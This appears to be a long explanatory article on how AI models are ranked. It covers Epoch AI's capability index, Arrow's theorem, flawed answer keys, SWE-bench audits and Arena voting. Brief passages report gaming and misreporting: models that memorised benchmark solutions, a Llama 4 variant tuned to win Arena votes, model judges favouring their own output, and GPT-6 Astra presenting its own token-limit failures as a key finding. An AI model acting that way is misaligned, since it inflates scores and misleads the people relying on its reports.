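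The difficulties have to be estimated from models tested on both benchmarks. Suppose model Z scores 82% on the easy benchmark and 38% on the hard one. Its score on the easy benchmark implies an ability of 1.5. A score of 38% means a model's ability is 0.5 below the benchmark's difficulty, so the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 2, which makes it possible to compare X and Y.

But an error in a linking model's score affects every model compared through it. If a fault in the harness had cut Z's score on the hard benchmark to 30%, that benchmark's estimated difficulty would rise to about 2.35, raising the estimated abilities of Y and every other model that had taken only the hard benchmark. More linking models reduce this risk, and they are also needed to estimate the slopes.

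Scores from two benchmarks can be linked through models that have results on both, but there are often few such models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined two versions of a test by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Only seven models in the sample had results on both versions. A gap between models on the old version corresponded to a gap about 1.2 times as large on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% increase in the size of gaps would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models.

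### How Epoch AI fits the index

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program started every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusted them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. This takes a few seconds and requires no new tests, because it uses existing scores.

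As with Bradley–Terry strengths, the data determine only the models' relative positions, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Slopes on this scale are much smaller than 1. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21, so a model has to gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

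The current version uses Bayesian statistics to find a range of plausible values for each model's ability, rather than a single best value, and reports the average with a 90% interval. These intervals can be wide compared with the gaps between the top models. In one set of results, Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points. Two more points of ability would raise a score of 50% to about 60% on ARC-AGI, or to 54% on WeirdML, so the lead isn't trivial if it is real. But showing that it is real would require estimates much more precise than the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

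The intervals also leave out some kinds of error. Epoch AI combines its own test results with scores from other leaderboards and from developers, who may have used different harnesses. Developers may also publish only their best results, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges. Although the method corrects for differences in how easy the tests were, it can't correct for poor results that a developer withholds. Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by running many tests itself and using independent leaderboards that publish every result.

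### What happens when tests become too easy

A test gives the most information about models that score near 50% on it. Under the noise assumptions in Epoch AI's method, a score of 95% leaves a model's ability more than twice as uncertain as a score of 50% on the same test, and a score of 99% leaves it five times as uncertain. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. A very strong model may not get an index value until harder benchmarks are available.

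Errors in an answer key make this worse. If 5% of the stored answers are wrong, a perfect model may score only 95%, and the formula will treat the missing points as a limit on the model's ability.

When almost every model scores close to 0% on a new benchmark, the scores show that the benchmark is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The first model to do well on one could get too much credit until enough other models have been tested to correct the estimate.

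An index like this can outlast any of the tests in it. The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and can still compare models released years apart. Artificial Analysis has added a similar index, the Progress Index, which its *AI Trends* uses to show improvement over time. But both indexes depend on a continuing supply of tests that are neither trivial nor impossible for the best models.

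### One ability or several?

The formula assumes that each model has a single ability. Ho and colleagues say this is false and that they chose it for simplicity. It is harder to determine how inaccurate the assumption is.

Different benchmarks rank models fairly similarly. Epoch AI compared the rankings from different benchmarks and found a median Spearman's rho of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. These values probably overstate how well benchmarks agree on frontier models, because some of the benchmarks cover models released years apart.

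Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for further abilities. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half the variation. It gave similar positive weights to very different benchmarks, as we would expect if it reflected a general ability.

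The second component had positive weights on tests of computer use and acting over many steps, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores from similar models. But Ho and colleagues found a related pattern in the errors of their formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics, and Fable's in software engineering, fit the same pattern.

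A strong first component can appear even without a single underlying ability. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for it. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters to a buyer with an unusual task. A high index value is good evidence that the model will do the task well in a deep world, but weak evidence in a contingent one unless a developer has trained for something similar.

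In late summer 2026, another group of researchers rebuilt the index to measure four abilities instead of one. They wanted to include people as test-takers, which a single scale handles badly. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the reverse. The four abilities that emerged were solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, completing agent tasks, and answering questions from older tests. This version predicted held-out scores much better than the one-ability version.

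However, the researchers had scores for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and many different sets of abilities fitted those scores about equally well. Repeated runs produced different answers until the researchers added assumptions, for example that a new release in a model family tends to be better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some of the human groups and older models differently. No frontier model had taken the tests that best define the fourth ability, so current models' positions on it came mainly from the assumptions. Several abilities describe the data better than one, but there isn't yet enough data to say with confidence what they are.

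### Voting cycles

If models have several abilities, benchmarks can disagree in a way that leaves no natural winner. Suppose three benchmarks rank three models as follows:

| Benchmark | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If each benchmark counts as one vote on which of two models is better, majority voting can fail to produce a ranking. For example, one benchmark might rank three models A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This couldn't happen if a single ability determined every score, because all three benchmarks would produce the same order.

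In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found cycles in Stanford's HELM results for MMLU. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and answer length. The researchers found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. But they searched for combinations that would produce one, and they mixed accuracy with speed and answer length, which often trade off against each other. Cycles should be rarer among benchmarks that all measure correctness.

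Averaging the ranks avoids cycles, but adding a model can still reverse the order of two others. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on world history by their average rank for accuracy, speed and length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on speed without affecting GPT-3.5. Claude fell to fifth overall and GPT-3.5 rose to fourth. They found such a reversal in 44 of the 57 subjects.

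### What Arrow's theorem implies

In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that defects of this kind are unavoidable for any rule that combines rankings. With at least three models and two benchmarks, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every benchmark puts A above B, the combined ranking does too.
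- The order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders those two.
- No single benchmark always decides the result.

Majority voting violates the second condition, and average rank violates the fourth. Any leaderboard that uses only the order of the models on each benchmark must violate at least one of the five conditions.

A sensible leaderboard is still possible despite the theorem, because real benchmarks don't produce every conceivable combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues looked for patterns that rule out cycles. In one of them, the models can be lined up so that, on each measure, performance peaks at one model and falls with distance on either side. This pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested. Majority voting works well in those cases.

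Arrow's result also concerns rankings, whereas benchmarks provide scores. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that social choice theory has since expanded to include methods that combine numerical scores and grades. A weighted average with fixed weights never produces a cycle, and adding a third model can't reverse the order of the first two. The ECI lacks the second guarantee because Epoch AI fits all the data together. New results for one model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, which can change other models' scores.

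The weighted average behaves well, but it relies on the strong assumption that a point on one benchmark is worth a known number of points on another. In the three-benchmark example, suppose the top model on each benchmark scores 80, the second 70 and the third 60. All three models then average 70. If stricter grading on benchmark 1 changes its scores to 70, 50 and 30 without changing the order, A comes first with an average of 67. If benchmark 3 had become stricter instead, C would have come first. The theorem doesn't determine which grading scale is right.

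### The case for and against a single number

Artificial Analysis accepts that its index has limits but is confident that it is a more useful summary for comparing models than any other metric. That claim is hard to prove, but a combined score does have advantages. It rests on many more questions than any one benchmark, so luck affects it less. It is also harder to manipulate, because a developer who trains a model for one of the index's nine tests raises its overall score only a little.

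Some evidence suggests that combined scores also predict performance better than most single benchmarks do. Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could predict METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The index accounted for 85% of the variation between models, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. A few benchmarks did better than the index, but each had results for at most 13 of the models.

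A single scale can also show trends that no individual test stays useful long enough to reveal. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing of such a scale depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ, so equal steps may not be equal gains in ability. This is a serious objection to claims about the speed of progress, but it matters much less for a ranking, because stretching part of the scale doesn't change the order of the models.

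The main objection to a single ranking is that few people need to know how capable a model is overall. A law firm, for example, has no use for a model's physics score. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low index value even if it is very capable in its own field. Costa reviewed 56 studies and other sources on measuring AI progress and found many useful measures, such as reliability, cost and results in real workplaces, but none that could replace all the others.

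Both publishers now also offer narrower rankings. Epoch AI has separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, and Artificial Analysis has them for fields including law, medicine and finance, where it bases its weights on how often each ability comes up in the profession's work. This gives the weights a justification that equal shares for coding and science don't have, at least for a buyer whose work resembles the profession's average.

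## Why are correct answers hard to get for frontier models?

A combined index can adjust for the difficulty of its tests, but not for the errors in their answer keys. Every score depends on a decision about which answers deserve credit, and that decision gets harder as models improve. The experts who could correct the keys are expensive, and they sometimes disagree for good reasons. Much useful work also has more than one good answer.

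Errors in an answer key matter more for strong models than for weak ones. Suppose a key has 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. If a model is right on 60% of the questions, its answers will differ from the key more than 400 times, and the key will be wrong in roughly one in ten of those cases. If a model is right on 97%, its answers might differ from the key only 80 times, and the key would be wrong in 50 of them. So when a frontier model's answer differs from the key, the key may be more likely to be wrong than the model.

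### How a bad key reverses a ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 50 of them. Model A answers all 50 of those correctly, along with 920 of the other 950. Model B answers 20 of the 50 correctly and gives the same wrong answer as the key on the other 30. It also answers 925 of the remaining 950 correctly.

| | 50 items with wrong keys | 950 items with correct keys | Score |
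|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, truly right | 50 | 920 | 97.0% |
| Model A, marked right | 0 | 920 | 92.0% |
| Model B, truly right | 20 | 925 | 94.5% |
| Model B, marked right | 30 | 925 | 95.5% |

A is really 2.5 points better than B, but B appears to lead by 3.5. Because of the wrong keys, A lost 50 marks it had earned, while B lost 20 but gained 30 it hadn't earned. This moved the gap by 60 marks, or 6 points. Wrong keys can move the gap by at most twice the share of keys that are wrong, which is 10 points here. Leading models are often only a point or two apart, so one wrong key in a hundred can be enough to put the wrong model first.

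If both models had been right on all 50 questions, each would have lost 5 points and their order would have stayed the same. The order can reverse only if one model agrees with the wrong keys more often than the other does. That could happen if B saw the key during training, or if B and whoever wrote the key learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

Only questions that the two models answered differently can affect the gap. The example has at most 85 of those, counting the 30 questions where B matched a wrong key and up to 55 that one of the models got wrong on its own. An auditor who only wants to know which model is better can ignore the other 915.

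### What audits of answer keys have found

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong sorts faulty items into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as a script that rejects "4.00" because the key has "4". Checking for all three by hand is slow. MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and few people could judge questions in more than a handful of those subjects.

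*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an early audit of MMLU, therefore covered only a subset of its questions. Annotators labelled the errors by type, going back to a question's original source where they could find it. Errors in this subset, called MMLU-Redux, were too common to ignore. The researchers also tried to repair the questions automatically, but this proved difficult even with the error labels.

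Current models are much better at finding errors. On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a study of 5,406 MMLU questions, which they gave to four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that on 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and it differed from the key's. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of the 69, and the key was wrong in every one. The models' shared answer was right in 61. One question asked what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The key's answer was that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP doesn't change, which is right because GDP counts only what a country produces.

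But correcting these 69 keys can't change the order of the 12 models, because they all gave the same answer and lost the same mark. Only errors on which models differ distort a ranking, and a search for unanimous disagreement misses those. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 keys among the 5,406 questions, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them.

*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of 12 models on medical exam questions, looked for errors of both kinds. Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 questions: the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, the 107 that all 12 models missed, and a random 60 of those that all 12 got right. It saw the question, the choices and the published answer key, but not the models' answers, and had to choose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined every question Claude had flagged,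 and 125 of the 136 flags stood.

Removing those 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points but hardly changed the ranking. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro had been tied, and Flash moved 0.3 points ahead. Faults were most common among the questions that every model missed, which don't affect the order. More than half of those questions were faulty, compared with 60 of the 445 on which the leading models disagreed. A reversal as large as the one between A and B is possible, but nothing close to that size happened here.

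### Software tests that reject working code

Test suites can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 problems from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, one set of tests fails on the original code and passes once the bug is fixed, and a second set checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model sees the bug report and the code but not the tests.

The "Verified" in SWE-bench Verified refers to a 2024 check in which software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company dropped the benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed whatever they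 flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a programmer had no reason to choose. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so any solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the model wasn't asked to do. One such problem comes from a code change that fixed three bugs. The description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three.

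About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could legitimately pass any of them, the best possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real progress.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of the original fixes or problem descriptions for some tasks. Gemini needed only a problem's ID number to recite much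 of its description and the exact change to the code.

These faults can distort a ranking more than the errors in the medical exam can, because a model that has memorized a project's history can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail. Model B gained its 30 unearned marks this way. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It didn't recalculate the ranking without the faulty problems, so the audit doesn't show which models had gained places unfairly.

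OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. This process found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

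By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Some of those have tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes. Others require details that a model can supply only by guessing or remembering them.

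Epoch AI launched a series of benchmark reviews in October 2026, as Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*. The series labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on eight more benchmarks. One passed, three were flawed, and four didn't come with enough information to judge.

### What expert answers cost

One response to faulty public material is to pay experts to write new questions, as Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did for *Humanity's Last Exam*. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised the project because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, according to the version published in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI reports that nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote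 the 2,500 questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. That is $200 per question, not including the cost of checking the answers.

The set still needed cleaning. Scale AI used models with web search to find questions whose answers might be online. People then checked each one, removed those that were easy to look up, and replaced some of them from a reserve pool. The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, the refined set of 1,000 questions in Artificial Analysis' index. Scores on a smaller set are less precise. For a model that scores 70%, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 0.9 points with 2,500 questions and 1.4 with 1,000. The smaller set is still better if the discarded questions were bad enough, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct wrong answer keys.

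Repairing a benchmark can take as much work as building it. Choosing the problems for SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 reviews by engineers. The audit that led OpenAI to stop using it took more than 800, and the engineers' part of the SWE-Bench Pro audit took another 1,430.

Expert grading costs the same again for every new model, whereas an answer key can be reused. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and a model's score is the share of its results that they judge at least as good. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Finding these differences required paying for the professionals' work and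 then paying people to judge every model's attempts.

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that graders used a rubric of what they would expect from an employee, so 100% means that Epoch AI could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. That score makes the work look better than it was, because the missing items were often the hard ones, and a manager would have rejected or sent back all of it.

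In Hong's November results, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's combined index. The gap might be partly luck, because hand grading keeps the number of tasks small. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 11 tasks would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so a 17-point lead would be convincing but a 10-point lead would not.

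A full ranking done this way might include 200 combinations of model and settings, which would produce 2,200 pieces of work across 11 tasks. Grading them at an hour each would take one person more than a year. A model judge would be far cheaper, but in Epoch AI's tests models preferred their own output to better human work. Statistical methods can reduce the number of expert grades needed, but experts still have to provide some.

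### When experts disagree

Asking more experts helps if the first one made a mistake. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. But if the question is ambiguous or the evidence is weak, asking more experts only gives a more precise estimate of how much they disagree.

Questions with no single correct answer can be much more common than questions with a wrong key. In the medical audit, *From Small to Large* reports 60 faulty questions among those on which the leading models disagreed. Only 4 had a wrong key and 2 an outdated one. Another 15 had an alternative answer that was just as defensible, and 39 were ambiguous or badly written. A better-informed doctor could correct the first 6 keys, but the other 54 questions have no single correct answer unless someone rewrites them.

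Experts also disagree about the tests. Three engineers reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, but other engineers later found most of the difficult ones faulty. The later group had more reason to be suspicious because a strong model had kept failing. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found that the engineers and the agent-assisted review agreed on the kind of fault in 74% of cases. Lax tests were the engineers' most common choice of main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review chose them for only 4.1%. Neither figure is obviously right, because how much a solution may leave out is partly a matter of professional standards.

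When experts disagree about the correct answers, the scoring method can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and experts split 60 to 40 between two answers on 100 of them. Model A gives the majority answer on 80 of those 100 and model B on 50, but B gets 20 more of the other 900 right. If evaluators count only the majority answer as correct, A leads by 10 marks. If they drop the disputed questions, B leads by 20. If they give each answer credit in proportion to the experts who chose it, A gets 56 marks on the disputed questions and B gets 50, so B leads by 14 overall.

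Dropping disputed questions is the simplest policy, and it is reasonable when they are badly worded. But when questions are disputed because the field is unsettled, dropping them removes the cases where users most need good judgment. It also tends to make the test easier, so the top models are harder to tell apart.

### When several answers are good

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a mathematical account of why some tasks have no single correct output. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as

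R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

X is the prompt and Y is the target output. H(Y) measures how uncertain the output is without the prompt, and I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. For example, if there are four equally likely outputs, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A prompt that rules out two of them removes 1 bit, so R* is 0.5. No model can exceed R*, however large it is, because it can't create information about the target that the prompt doesn't contain.

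Majumdar then divides the shortfall into two parts:

1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

The resolvable part, δ_r, comes from missing facts that someone could have supplied. For example, if the two remaining outputs differ only in British or American spelling, one more line in the prompt would show which one is correct. The subjective part, δ_u, depends on things with no fixed value, such as a reader's taste, so more information cannot remove it.

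Tasks fall into three kinds, depending on whether their answers can be verified. Formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs are fully verifiable, because the prompt determines what counts as correct. Medical diagnosis and factual questions are verifiable in principle, though a doctor may need another test or a model may need to look something up. Creative writing and open-ended advice are unverifiable, because people with all the relevant facts can still want different things.

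The argument limits how well a model can match a particular target, not how good its answer can be. Two very different essays can both be excellent. For code, Majumdar treats all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent, which raises the ceiling to 1 even though the programs differ line by line. Essays have no test suite to define which are equivalent. The theorem therefore shows why similarity to one reference essay is a poor measure of quality. Such a measure would favour the model whose writing happens to be closest to the reference author's taste.

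Published scores are consistent with this. Majumdar compared the best score on each of a set of benchmarks with how close the top five models' scores were. On mathematics benchmarks with exact checks where the top models scored close together, the best scores were nearly perfect. On most writing benchmarks, and on two ambiguous question-answering tests, Natural Questions and QuAC, the top models also scored close together, but well below the maximum. Subjectivity may not be the only reason, since errors in the answer key or an inconsistent grader would also stop scores from reaching 100%.

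### Revising the key during the evaluation

Evaluators can treat the answer key as a draft. In a procedure called audit-then-score, an answer that conflicts with the key triggers a review. If the reviewer finds that the key is wrong or incomplete, the evaluators revise it before they calculate the final scores.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, went back to the original exam for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. The researchers found two wrong answers in the key for a high school exam's 25 multiple-choice questions, and none in the other two exams they checked. The other questions they checked were hard, or depended on a picture or on another question.

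The same approach can add good answers that a question's writer didn't think of. *The Shared Word* (2026) tests models on Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit three clues. When the researchers reviewed answers that had been marked wrong, they found some that fitted all three clues. But they had reviewed only a few models' answers, which was unfair to the other models. There were 18,866 different wrong answers, too many to check, so they reviewed every answer that had come up at least six times, added the valid ones to the key and rescored every model. A valid answer that only one unusual model gave could still be marked wrong.

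The example with models A and B shows how much it matters which answers evaluators review. Suppose they review only the 45 answers for which B lost a mark. They find 20 wrong keys, correct them and rescore both models. B now has 97.5% and A has 94%, so the weaker model's lead hasn't shrunk. The evaluators missed the 30 wrong keys that B matched, because B got credit for those answers. If they instead review the questions on which A and B gave different answers, they find and correct those 30 keys. The scores become 95% for A and 92.5% for B. Both are 2 points too low because 20 keys are still wrong, but the order and the gap are right.

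A revised answer key also makes earlier scores out of date. A leaderboard has to keep every model's answers so that it can regrade them, and publish which version of the key it used. Otherwise a new model could rank higher only because it was graded with a key that accepted more answers.

Agreement among models is a good way to decide which answer keys an expert should check first. All 12 models were right in 61 of the 63 cases that Yue and Vance settled, but agreement may be less reliable on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 of GPQA's science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they sometimes chose the same wrong option with high confidence. The sample was small, and one of the comparisons, with only 12 such questions, wasn't statistically significant. Still, a reviewer who trusted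 the models' agreement would have replaced correct keys with wrong ones.

### Tasks that a program can check

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language. It accepts any valid proof, including one that no expert has thought of, so grading does not depend on an answer key that may be wrong or omit good answers. A person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but only once per problem, however many models attempt it.

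Software tests are meant to offer the same freedom, but the two SWE-bench audits show that real tests fall far short. OpenAI says good tests should accept any working solution and resist shortcuts. It traces much of the trouble to tests that programmers wrote to check one particular change, and it now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for evaluating models. That would avoid many of the faults but bring back the cost of experts. Checking the experts' work should become cheaper, though, because AI agents can now inspect tasks in much greater depth than was practical before.

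Checkable tasks are those with results a program can verify, such as mathematics and programming problems. They leave out much of what an office worker does, such as deciding which question is worth asking, choosing what to leave out of a report, or advising someone whose aims are unclear. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work like coding and data analysis than on open-ended work, so a ranking based on checkable tasks tests models mostly where they are strong.

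Two of the failures in their study would be hard for a program to catch. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code ran and the numbers were real, but the conclusion was wrong. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow, but it put so much information into one graphic that readers would have struggled to find the point. A human designer given the same task produced a simple chart.

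## Can human votes replace an answer key?

The voting website Arena needs no answer key because visitors ask their own questions and judge the answers themselves. Zheng and colleagues described the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later called LMArena before taking its current name.

### From a prompt to a rating

Each vote on Arena comes from a "battle," in which two anonymous models answer a visitor's prompt and the visitor picks an answer or declares a tie. Arena discards the vote if a model gave away its identity. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

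Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the remaining votes to get one rating per model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, allows new and leading models to appear more often than others. Arena reweights the battles so this doesn't bias the ratings. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed. With 1,000 votes, the win rate between evenly matched models has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 Elo points.

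In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary single-model chats, after an experiment that turned 10% of those chats into battles. These votes had two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias to estimate it and remove it from the ratings.

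### What a vote measures

Arena's founders wanted to measure satisfaction. *Chatbot Arena*, a set of slides by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, calls satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Problems arise when readers take the ranking as evidence of which model is more often correct.

A ranking can still be correct when some voters can't judge the answers. Suppose model A gives better answers than model B, and half the voters can tell the difference and choose A 70% of the time. If the other half choose at random, A wins 60% of votes overall. The order is still right, but confirming it takes about four times as many votes as it would if all voters could tell the difference. If the other half instead judge by appearance and choose B 75% of the time, A wins only 47.5% overall, and collecting more votes makes the wrong order look more certain.

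Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the voter preferred an answer with an invented detail about what Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI has a commercial interest in finding crowd votes unreliable. Even if its figure is right, noisy votes can still produce a useful ranking, as long as the errors don't consistently favour the same models.

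Developers can try to make the errors favour them. In April 2025 Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena. According to Surge AI, when the model was asked what time it was, it responded with bulleted options, bold text and emoji instead of a simple answer. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version for human preference. Arena then added the publicly released version.

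The ranking also depends on the prompts, and visitors ask whatever they like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) points to a set of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. When Arena introduced a separate leaderboard for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of all prompts qualified. A model that wins 70% of the votes against a rival on those prompts and 48% on the rest wins just 49.2% overall, so it can rank below the rival even if experts strongly prefer it.

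### Adjusting for style

In 2024 the research group that then ran Arena tried to separate style from substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γd)

Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. For length, d is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, rescaled so that its standard deviation is 1. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

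The relative length of two models' answers varies from prompt to prompt. If model A wins more often when its answer is longer, the fit attributes that part of its success to length. LMSYS estimated a coefficient γ of 0.249 for length, but only 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text.

If A wins 55% of its battles against B, the unadjusted gap in strength is 0.20. If A's answers are always one standard deviation longer, adjusting for length subtracts 0.25. The adjusted gap is −0.05, so B should win 51% of battles in which the answers are equally long. In LMSYS's data, the adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

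It's not clear that the adjusted ranking is more accurate. A longer answer may be better because it explains its reasoning, in which case subtracting the effect of length removes some of the credit it deserves. LMSYS acknowledged this and planned randomised trials.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined 137,293 votes from compar:IA, the French government's equivalent of Arena. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when users voted after the first reply, but only 7% higher odds when they voted after a longer conversation. Users chose whether to continue, so this doesn't prove that longer conversations make people less susceptible to formatting.

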